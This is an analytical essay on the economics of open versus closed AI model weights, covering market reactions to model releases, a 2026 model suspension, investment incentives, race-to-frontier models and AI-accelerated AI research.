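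*Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, by Impink and Wright, compares software start-ups that adopted generative AI with similar ones that did not. Start-ups that used it in open product development raised about 15% less funding, especially in markets where many similar companies had also adopted it. Start-ups that aimed at broad markets and adopted early raised about 30% more. The lower funding may reflect the difficulty of keeping an advantage from a tool that everyone can use, though customers could be better off if all the products improved. The study compares start-ups by whether they chose to adopt, so it can't show what would have happened if a model had stayed closed.

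Download counts are a poor measure of adoption. Meta (2025) announced in March that its Llama models had been downloaded more than a billion times. But a server that fetches the weights every time it restarts can add thousands of downloads without adding a user, while a host may download a model once and serve it to a million people. The Open Source Initiative reports that Hugging Face holds more than two million models, and that about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads. Many of the rest are adapted versions of other models, and a count of models treats an afternoon's experiment the same as a medical product. These counts can show which models people prefer to build on, but not how much people would have built on closed models instead.

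### What investors expected

Investors have money at stake, so financial market prices offer a rough forecast of how a model release will affect the economy. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined yields on US government bonds (the annual return a buyer gets) around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, long-term yields typically rose by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) for open models and fell by about 10 for closed ones.

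Yields can rise when people expect to be richer in future, because they have less reason to save and borrowers must offer them more. Investors may have expected open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, and may also have expected many companies to borrow to buy machines and train their own versions. But the first explanation implies that closed releases made investors more pessimistic about growth, which is strange when the technology is so similar. Open and closed releases might also have happened to coincide with different economic news.

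Daniel Björkegren found that neither a model's score nor its distance from the frontier explained the pattern in yields, and that yields moved similarly around Chinese and non-Chinese open releases. The difference between open and closed releases held up better in his checks than the rise around open releases alone. I doubt that the releases caused movements this large. If each of the 23 open releases had permanently added 10 basis points, together they would have raised yields by 2.3 percentage points, when the average long-term yield was about 4.25%. I also doubt it because the list includes Google's Gemma models, which are small and designed to run on modest hardware.

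Taboga compared share prices around two Chinese releases:

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index of large American companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |

R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Many investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. They were wrong, at least over the next year, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion. Kimi K3 cost $15, much closer to the price of leading closed models. According to Taboga, K3 brought another strong competitor into the market, which hurt companies like Zhipu that sold similar models and had little else to sell, whereas Alibaba also has shops and cloud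 computing.

Both periods fell in earnings season, and in July 2026 the fighting between the United States and Iran intensified again. Taboga therefore treats the figures as descriptive. Moonshot had only promised Kimi K3's weights at that point, so investors were reacting to a strong new model and a plan to open it.

### When the United States cut off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a leading closed model, the US Department of Commerce unexpectedly ordered the company to stop offering it and the related Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, even those living in the United States (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to a notice reproduced by Willison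 (2026). The suspension was a good chance to test whether losing a closed model pushes people towards open ones.

The independent blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives weekly shares of OpenRouter's traffic. I have added up the figures for some of the developers.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
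| Google and OpenAI | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The post concludes that Z.ai's GLM models took most of Anthropic's lost share. But the four other Chinese developers lost 8.5 points after the week of 9 June, more than Z.ai gained, so the combined share of all five fell slightly. Anthropic's loss also looks larger because the comparison starts in the week Fable 5 launched. Measured from the week before, the loss was only 1.5 points. The zeros for Z.ai cannot be right, because the post's daily figures show that its older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total.

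Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. The blog post dates the public weights to 17 June, while *Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street Institute, dates the release to 13 June. GLM-5.2 was cheap, strong at coding and free to download, so it would have attracted users even if Fable 5 had stayed available. Open models had been gaining for months, and Tunguz observes that their use jumps whenever new ones come out. Competing closed models were also hard to get. Forkast reports that the government limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved organisations. R Street argues that such restrictions push users towards Chinese models. That may be true over several years, but these four weeks are weak evidence for it.

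Many programmers moved to another closed model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. During the suspension, 74.6% of the code changes they proposed with Claude's help were labelled as made with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a coding benchmark. The figure covers only work labelled as Claude's, so it excludes anything they did with GLM. The total number of changes they proposed, with or without Claude, did not fall, averaging 4.8 a day per developer before Fable 5 came out and 5.0 during the suspension.

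Projects accepted 1.4 percentage points more of these developers' changes within a week when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality, because in a sample that Yining Hua checked, the person who wrote the change had also accepted it in 95% of cases. Still, if the developers could manage so easily without the strongest model, few had an urgent reason to look for an open one.

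The suspension lasted less than three weeks and affected a model that had been on sale for three days, so hardly any company could have built a product around it. Losing a model that thousands of products had relied on for a year would be a much better test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends preparing for such a loss by keeping copies of open weights and the machines to run them. Access through a host may not be enough, because a government that can cut off a closed model can also order hosts to stop serving a foreign open-weight one.

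## Whether openness weakens or strengthens the incentive to invest

Some of the money people save by using open-weight models would otherwise have gone to the companies that train the best models. Those companies fund their next models from sales or from investors who expect sales. If open-weight models take away enough of that funding, progress at the frontier could slow even as more people use AI.

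Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and is worth $5 billion to its users. Economists call the share of that value the developer can capture *appropriability*. If the share is 30%, the developer earns $1.5 billion and trains the model. If copying cuts the share to 15%, the developer would earn only $750 million, so it doesn't train the model and users lose the $5 billion. Once a model exists, though, any price above the cost of running it keeps out people who would have benefited. Free access therefore gets the most value from existing models, but revenue from higher prices funds future ones.

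### Why companies publish anyway

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) applied this trade-off to AI. He pointed out that companies would still do some research even if they had no secrets or patents. Copying takes time, so an inventor can use an idea before its competitors do. A company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that finds a better way to extract ore profits from its own deposits even if other companies copy the technique. Doing research also keeps a company's staff able to understand research done elsewhere. And because researchers build their reputations by publishing, a company that lets them publish can hire better ones. Sharing also saves the money that companies spend repeating one another's experiments.

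Bostrom argued that a rule making every developer publish would lower the expected reward for all of them, but he could not say whether it would speed up or slow down progress. If a single developer chose to be more open than was good for its profits, he thought progress would probably speed up, especially if it shared theory or better training methods. But he assumed that the developer would otherwise have spent the lost income on consumption, not research. That assumption may fit a charity, but a company that would have spent the money on computing power does less research when it loses income. Even under Bostrom's assumption, openness can slow progress. He cited a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions from a philanthropist sometimes crowd out more commercial research than they replace.

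### When copying helps the inventor

The economists James Bessen and Eric Maskin argue in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (2009) that being copied can raise an inventor's profit. This happens when each invention builds on the last, as Microsoft's Excel built on the earlier spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, and when different companies try different approaches, so that two are more likely to succeed than one.

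A hypothetical company has just made an invention worth $100 million. Each further invention is worth the same but depends on the one before, and the work ends at the first failure. An attempt costs a company $10 million and has a 60% chance of success. If a rival copies each invention and makes its own independent attempt at the next, the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises to 84%.

| | No copying | Rival copies and takes half the sales |
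|---|---|---|
| Income from the current invention | $100 million | $50 million |
| Expected number of further inventions | 1.5 | 5.25 |
| Expected profit from them | $125 million | $200 million |
| Total | $225 million | $250 million |

Copying halves the company's income from the current invention, but the longer run of later inventions more than makes up for the loss. However, if competition also lowered prices so that the company kept only 40% of the value of each invention, its total would fall to $187.5 million and it would be better off without the rival.

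Bessen and Maskin's argument requires copying to be slow or to need specialised skills. They accept that if anyone could copy an invention immediately, inventors would earn nothing without protection. A published training method meets their conditions quite well, because only companies with large budgets and skilled staff can use it at the frontier, and those companies do their own research. Published weights meet the conditions badly, because a hosting company can sell the same model within days. Hosting companies usually don't train models themselves, so the developer loses sales without gaining anyone who might make the next discovery.

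As evidence, Bessen and Maskin note that after American courts strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, the companies that acquired most of the new patents spent less on research relative to their sales. This fits the rise in follow-on work after judges struck down computer patents, but the software industry was changing in many other ways at the time.

### Which models companies open

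Most companies that publish weights sell something else that free models make more valuable. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Outsiders may improve an open model or find its faults without being paid. A free model also limits what rivals can charge, which hurts a company that makes its money from selling models much more than one that makes it from advertising.

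Habibi, who also measured activity on GitHub after the LLaMA release, built a model of this choice. A company owns a language model and some share of the products that can use it. If it keeps the model closed, it earns licence fees from everyone else, but only its own work improves the model. If it opens the model, it earns no fees, but outsiders' work improves it too:

closed: next quality = *q* + ψ*K*(own)

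open: next quality = *q* + ψ*K*(own) + φ*K*(others)

Here *q* is current quality, *K* is the computing power each side uses, and ψ and φ set how much that computing improves the model. The company opens its model if its own products gain more from faster improvement than it loses in fees. The bigger its lead over the best free model, the more it could charge, so above a certain lead it keeps the model closed.

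Mid-sized companies have the most reason to open their models. A small company has few products that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to collect fees. A company that already owns most of the products makes most of the improvements itself and gains little from outsiders. Habibi argues that even the technology giants fall in the middle range, because language models have so many uses that no company's products cover more than a modest share of them.

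The model also suggests two ways openness affects investment. A closed leader charges less than it could, because customers who left would help improve the free alternative. As the free alternative improves, a small company gains less from developing its own model, until only large companies still find it worthwhile.

Habibi tested the prediction about leads on 86 language models, using their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test marked out of 100. A model 10 points further ahead of the best open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than other organisations to open a model, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other companies. A model's own performance made no difference once Habibi accounted for its lead. These are correlations, and a handful of developers,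 mainly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made most of the leading closed models. These developers may have kept their models closed for other reasons, such as safety.

Other theories also predict that companies keep their best work to themselves. Anton and Yao (2004) explain why companies rely more on secrecy as an invention becomes more significant. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a developer opens weak models to attract users and closes strong ones that can earn money without outside help.

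### Whether giving a model away pays

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure what companies gain from openness. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored the openness of each model's weights, licence, data and other parts, and counted how many outside developers built on it each month. They assumed that companies chose their degree of openness to maximise profit, which means a little more openness would cost a company as much as it brought in.

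One study estimated that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, and concluded that companies expect to recover the rest through better future models. Outside developers produce data, training recipes and reports of faults that the owner can use in its next model. An extra hundred developers building on a model was associated with a successor that scored 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1. That is about a fifth of the average score of 0.25, but the estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero. Popular models may also have come from companies that were improving quickly anyway.

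Alibaba was the only owner with a clear immediate benefit. Jamison and Yu also found that openness attracted fewer extra developers to better models, and the estimated effect turned negative above a quality score of about 0.43. The best model in their data scored 0.575. They suggest that strong models are too large for most people to run, which would give companies another reason to keep them closed.

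I am more confident that current income doesn't explain openness than I am in the estimated size of the future benefit. Jamison and Yu inferred that benefit from what companies chose to do, so a company that opened its models by mistake, or to please its government, would appear to expect a large reward. To calculate the costs, they first assumed a value per user about eighty times their later estimate, and the calculation became unstable when they tried to make the two agree.

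### What a rule might do to prices

A company that had to open its models could change its prices in response. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with an economic model of three companies: a developer, a customer that adapts the developer's model for its own users, and a rival developer that arrives later. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, but it also makes it easier for the customer to switch to the rival. Experience with the first developer's model gives the customer a reason to stay, because it makes that developer's next model cheaper to adapt.

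If experience matters little, the developer charges a high price, opens everything and lets the customer leave. If experience matters more, the developer still charges a high price but restricts openness to keep the customer. If experience matters a great deal, the developer charges a low price and opens most of the model, because the customer gains so much experience that it stays anyway.

A rule requiring full openness can backfire in the last case. Under the rule, the customer would leave no matter what the developer did, so the developer would have no reason to keep its price low. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The table uses the numbers from their illustration, with the value of experience (*k* in their model) set to 0.26.

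| | Developer chooses | Rule requires full openness |
|---|---|---|
| Price per use at first | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Openness at first (maximum 1.5) | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Customer's adaptation effort at first | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Customer's adaptation effort later | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total benefit to everyone | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The rule adds very little openness here and reduces the total benefit by about 3%. With these numbers, the trap appears only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range the economic model covers. Elsewhere in the range, the rule does no harm or helps. Xu and colleagues also find that the trap can disappear if customers can carry their experience over to another developer's model, and the large shifts between models on OpenRouter suggest many can. The economic model holds the quality of the developers' AI models fixed, so it doesn't cover whether such a rule would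 reduce spending on training.

### If every laboratory shared everything at once

A company's reward may depend on being first as well as on how much it can charge, and secrecy could then make companies move faster than they would like. Li Gan, whose equation described how a follower catches up with a leader, modelled such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The race lasts from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms the best human scientists in every field.

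Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster progress is more dangerous because it gives safety research less time to keep up, and a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over two rivals that are tied with each other raises its chance from 33% to 55%.

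A racing laboratory will accept another month's delay only if it lowers the accumulated danger by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly cost of waiting for income, κ how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values of *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If the three laboratories acted together, it would be only *r*, or 0.25%. A laboratory acting alone bears only a third of the danger it adds, which raises *r* to *Nr*, and it can also take the prize from its rivals, which accounts for the rest of the threshold.

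Gan then supposes that every laboratory immediately publishes all its capabilities findings. No laboratory can get ahead, so working faster no longer helps it win the prize. Each laboratory's research also advances all of them together, so extra work saves it a third of the usual time and adds a third of the usual danger. Because both shrink equally, the laboratory weighs them as the whole group would, and the threshold falls to 0.25%.

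| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings private, laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds but still competes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All findings shared at once, or a common speed limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

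The figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that the laboratories would spend half their computing on research. When he lowered the risk at full speed to 25%, a speed limit still cut the risk to about 4%, but the racing threshold fell from 33 times the shared threshold to about 7 times.

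The result holds only if laboratories face a serious shared danger that delay reduces, and if they recognise that danger. If extra time did not make AI safer, even laboratories acting together would have no reason to slow down. A company that thought a catastrophe very unlikely would have little reason to be cautious just because its rivals could read its research.

Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of his ideal. Companies publish late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing late gives a laboratory a head start, and with his value of κ, a three-month lead raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 39%. A laboratory that publishes most of its findings but keeps the best private could gain more. Publishing only the weights is even further from the ideal.

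Gan's model also leaves out the trade-off between free use and future reward. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories earn, and that the value of the prize doesn't fall when everyone shares. In the model, sharing slows laboratories because they no longer gain by hurrying, not because they run short of money. Gan also fixes the amount of safety research and ignores income from customers during the race, and he notes that laboratories able to change their plans along the way might behave differently.

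### Why close followers might speed leaders up

Bostrom feared that openness would have the opposite effect. If sharing code and science brought several developers level just before very advanced AI arrived, none could risk a safety measure that caused delay. Gan's equations partly support this when sharing is incomplete. Adding a competitor whose research stays private raises the threshold from 5.0% with two laboratories to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The share of computing each devotes to capability research rises from 11% to 50% to 95%. Open weights could have this effect if they helped new companies reach the frontier without making anyone share their latest findings. The rise partly reflects Gan's assumption that total danger stays the same as laboratories join. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, each laboratory may do less research, although total risk still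 rose in the cases he calculated.

Followers can also speed up a leader by taking its customers. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a month while its model is better than every free one, and nothing once a free model matches it. To regain the lead and that income, it would have to build a new model for $2 billion.

| Time followers need to catch up | New models a year | Yearly cost of new models | Yearly income |
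|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| 3 months | 4 | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| 1 month | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Cutting the lag from six months to three doubles spending on new models, although each may be a smaller step forward. If the lag is below two months, no model earns back its cost and the company stops. Real companies also earn money from reliable service, familiar products and long contracts, so they could keep going with a lag shorter than two months.

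Cloutier and colleagues found that the leading companies released models more often as followers got closer. Those companies also had more computing power and increasingly capable AI to help with their research, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to pressure from followers.

### What companies have done

OpenAI's releases fit Habibi's theory well. In August 2025 it published the weights of its gpt-oss models under a licence that allows commercial use, but kept its flagship models closed. Google also publishes the weights of smaller models and keeps its best ones closed.

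Meta fits Habibi's theory less well. It published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but kept Muse Spark closed at its launch in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the model mainly served Meta's own products, with access for selected partners, and that Meta hoped to open later versions. Habibi's theory suggests that a large company with a small lead should open its model, and Muse Spark was only slightly ahead of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released twelve days later. Licence fees don't explain the decision either, since Meta was selling little access then. It may have wanted to keep its work from rivals or to start selling access later. In July, according to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg was promoting Muse Spark 1.1 as a strong model at very low cost.

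Meta's move away from openness is also evidence against a large future benefit from it. Jamison and Yu's data end six months before Muse Spark, and they describe Meta as strongly focused on future rewards. If openness had been greatly improving each new generation of its models, Meta would have had good reason to stay open.

A single theory doesn't easily explain Chinese developers' choices either. Alibaba sells cloud services, which gives it an obvious reason to open Qwen. Yet it kept Qwen 3.6 Max closed, even though Kimi K2.6, released the same day, scored about as well. Moonshot has few other products, so Habibi's theory predicts that it would keep its models closed. Instead it published the weights of Kimi K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka ranked first among open-weight models in December 2026. The theory by Qiu and colleagues offers two possible reasons, that openness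 builds a developer's reputation and that it passes the cost of running the model to others. Moonshot also sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, so it briefly had no competition from other hosts.

Investors kept funding the closed developers while open-weight models were only months behind. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, from July 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of all venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of the year. Its author had warned in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for investors in frontier laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much more powerful models and greatly increased their revenue.

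This is good evidence that a lag of several months still left enough reward to pay for frontier research, but investors might have paid even more without open models. The money also went to two companies that were already ahead. That fits Habibi's prediction that good free models discourage smaller developers from training their own, although the cost of training would favour large companies anyway. Most of the commitments came before Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July, when Axios began to see pressure on the investors' expected returns. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had just signed a public letter supporting open weights, and Axios suggests that all three expected open models to increase demand for what they sell.

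## Adding the effects together: a calculation for the frontier

Openness can bring outsiders' work to the frontier, but it may also change how much the leading laboratories spend. The *idea production function*, a formula from growth economics, puts both effects on one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Charles Jones's version to AI. That version needs one extra term to cover openness.

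### The formula

With outsiders included, the formula is

pace of progress = θ(*R* + *sE*)^λ

*R* is the research effort of the leading laboratories, meaning their staff and the computing power they use for experiments. *E* is everyone else's effort, and *s* is the share of it that reaches the frontier because of openness. That share excludes work the laboratories never use and work they would have obtained anyway. It also excludes the faster catching-up in Gan's diffusion equation, unless the followers' findings flow back to the leaders. θ is productivity, which covers everything else, such as the quality of research tools and the difficulty of the remaining problems.

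The elasticity λ determines how much extra effort raises the pace of progress. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. λ can be below 1 because, for example, researchers repeat one another's work.

Suppose, in an invented example, that λ is 0.5 and *sE* equals 20% of *R*. The pace rises by about 9.5%, since the square root of 1.2 is about 1.095. If the laboratories also lose sales to free models and cut *R* by 10%, total effort is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 times what it would have been without openness, and the gain shrinks to about 4.9%. If they cut *R* by 20%, total effort is the same as it would have been without openness, and the gain disappears. The value of λ affects the size of a gain or loss, but whether there is a gain depends only on whether *sE* is larger than the cut in *R*.

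### Why the extra speed fades

θ falls as researchers use up the easier ideas. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the *return to research*, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level. By one 2024 estimate it tripled every year. Research effort roughly tripled too, so the return was about 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the economy, uses 1.25, based on work in areas such as computer vision and computer chess. Either way, the laboratories had to multiply their effort every year just to keep progress steady.

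A permanent 20% addition to effort therefore raises the level of progress but not its long-run growth rate. Effort that triples every year grows by 20% in two months, so once the extra speed has worn off, the laboratories stay about two months ahead of where they would have been. With λ at 0.5 and a return to research of 1, the initial 9.5% speed-up halves in about 15 months. If the laboratories also cut *R* by 10%, the lasting lead is about one month. Either lead lasts only if outside effort keeps growing as fast as the laboratories' own, which would be hard for university groups.

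### Estimates for each term

Most of the evidence on λ comes from outside AI. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.56, many from studies of patents. Over that range, the 20% addition speeds up progress by 2% to 11%. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a review that also found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. For AI itself, people mostly assume a value. Gan uses 0.5, so four times the computing power doubles the pace. *GATE* uses 0.4 in one calculation and 0.14 in another.

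The formula covers only better methods, but the frontier also advances because companies use more computing power to train each model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it accounts for about 42% of the combined growth, measured in logarithms. A 9.5% speed-up in methods then speeds up the whole frontier by about 4%, and a 4.9% speed-up by about 2%. A newer estimate, that efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole training process, would raise that share to about 60%.

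A loss of income can reduce both research effort and training compute. Suppose it permanently cuts each by 10%, while outsiders still add research effort equal to 20% of the original level. With a return to research of 1, methods eventually become 10% more efficient than they would have been, but training runs are 10% smaller. Since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, the frontier ends up about 1% behind where it would have been. The break-even cut is then about 9.5%, less than half of the 20% in the simple formula.

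No study seems to have measured *s*. The nearest evidence is Barnett's list of 36 techniques used in two strong open-weight models. Seven of the techniques came from universities. If every technique counts equally, universities added 7 to the companies' 29, or 24%. That is close to the 20% in the example, but the list covers published methods, not weights, and some of the techniques would have been discovered anyway.

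Releasing weights alone probably adds much less. If a release raises outside activity by 13%, the most plausible reading of Habibi's LLaMA estimate, and *sE* was already 20% of *R*, total effort rises from 1.2 to 1.226 times *R* and the pace rises by about 1%. The programming contests, where visible code was associated with 2.3 times as many records, can't show how large the effect is. With λ at 0.5, matching that ratio would require outsiders to add more than four times the laboratories' effort.

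For each laboratory, outside effort also includes its rivals' work. If five equal laboratories keep everything secret, each one's rivals together put in four times its own effort. If publication let a laboratory use 5% of that work, *sE* would be 20% of *R*. If it could use 25%, *sE* would equal *R* and the pace would rise by 41%. Sharing among the leading laboratories could therefore speed up progress far more than universities' contributions do, provided it didn't also remove the laboratories' reasons to hurry, as it did in Gan's model of a race.

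The change in *R* is just as poorly measured. Theories of investment differ even on its direction, because close followers can take a leader's income or push the leader to work faster.

### When testing is the scarce step

So far *R* has combined people and computing power, but outsiders mostly contribute ideas, and someone still has to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that separates the two:

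software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles progress, so this formula implies a λ of 1 for effort as a whole. If only ideas increase, progress grows according to the first exponent alone.

The labour exponent is uncertain. An efficient company spends on each input in proportion to that input's contribution, so budgets give a rough estimate. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) estimates that research organisations generally spend about 20% on capital, such as equipment, and 80% on labour. For AI models, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are only about a third of development costs. If outsiders add 20% more ideas, progress speeds up by 16% with a labour exponent of 0.8, by 11% with 0.55 and by 6% with a third.

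Most research compute goes to testing ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. When a laboratory has more ideas than it has compute to test, an idea from outside joins the same queue, and the laboratory gains nothing by testing it in place of an equally good one.

Few outsiders have the computing power to run large tests, and small tests may lead them to discard methods that would work well in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that pretraining methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for models at frontier scale but only 1.5 for small ones.

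Ideas that save computing power, such as FlashAttention, are different, because they free up the scarce input. Published failures can also save compute. If they let a laboratory skip one experiment in ten, its research compute goes 11% further, and with Greenblatt's exponents its progress speeds up by about 5%.

### AI that does AI research

Until recently, *R* grew because companies hired people and bought chips. Now their own models do some of the research. METR spent eleven weeks examining this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute was not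 the cause.

The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes this, arguing that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute to keep up with its faster researchers, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. Other causes are possible. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

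Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much help researchers are getting. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before to account for the whole speed-up. If labour and research compute matter equally, the labour exponent is 0.5, so labour must have increased by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Since ideas are also getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that labour has now increased about tenfold.

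This changes the weight of outside work. The table uses illustrative figures and assumes that AI multiplies the laboratories' effort by ten, that *sE* was 20% of *R* before that, and that λ is 0.5.

| AI help for outsiders | *sE* as a share of *R* | Gain in pace from outside work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1.0% |
| Effort multiplied by four | 8% | 3.9% |
| Effort multiplied by ten | 20% | 9.5% |

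If the best models stay inside the laboratories, outsiders' work becomes a small addition to a much larger total. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and 20% expected a public release. The most common reasons given for keeping the models private were that a release would help competitors and that the companies needed the computing power for their own research. Those who expected a release mostly pointed to the companies' need for revenue.

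Strong open weights could move outsiders from the first row towards the last, but probably not all the way. The first row understates where outsiders start, because they can already pay to use closed models. If closed models multiply outsiders' effort by four, open weights that raised the multiple to ten would speed up the frontier by about 5%, not 8.5%. To move outsiders to the last row, the weights would also have to be as good as the laboratories' internal models, but today's open-weight models trail even the closed models on sale.

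Outsiders would also need chips to run the models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models on "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. This is a loose figure, not a measurement, but even a 100x gap would matter, because a research model is most useful when thousands of copies can run at once.

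AI help also worsens the compute bottleneck. In Greenblatt's formula, labour can replace compute fairly easily, but Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how easily was inconclusive. If the two are poor substitutes, progress could follow 2/(1/labour + 1/compute), which depends mostly on the scarcer input. The table compares two kinds of outside contribution under this second formula.

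| | 20% more ideas | Methods that make computing power go 20% further |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and computing power in balance | +9.1% | +9.1% |
| AI has multiplied labour by ten | +1.5% | +17.9% |

In the second row, extra ideas from outside are worth almost nothing, even if outsiders have the same AI help as the laboratories. A free improvement to PyTorch that made every experiment cheaper would be worth about twice as much as before.

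Better models also make the next ones easier to develop, which enlarges every other effect. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9%. The estimate relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports of a fourfold speed-up, which is probably too high, but the effect per point has probably been growing. A 1% improvement in methods adds about 0.065 points to the index, so it raises research productivity by about 0.6%. With a return to research of 1, this eventually improves methods by another 0.6%, then by 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5% including the original 1%.

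A permanent 20% addition from outsiders would then make methods more than 50% more efficient in the long run, instead of 20%, though the full gain would take years to arrive. The same feedback loop also enlarges the loss if openness cuts the laboratories' budgets. At about 15% per point, the series would no longer converge, and a one-time contribution could raise the growth rate itself.

### Low, middle and high cases

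The next table uses the simple formula again. The middle column is the worked example with the 10% cut in *R*. The low and high values are judgments based on the evidence above. For instance, *sE* might be 5% of *R* if laboratories keep their best models to themselves, and 40% if the leaders publish more of their methods. In the last column, one number changes at a time and the other two stay at their middle values.

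| | Low | Middle | High | Change in pace if only this varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sE* as a share of *R* | 5% | 20% | 40% | −2.5% to +14.0% |
| Change in *R* | −20% | −10% | +10% | 0% to +14.0% |
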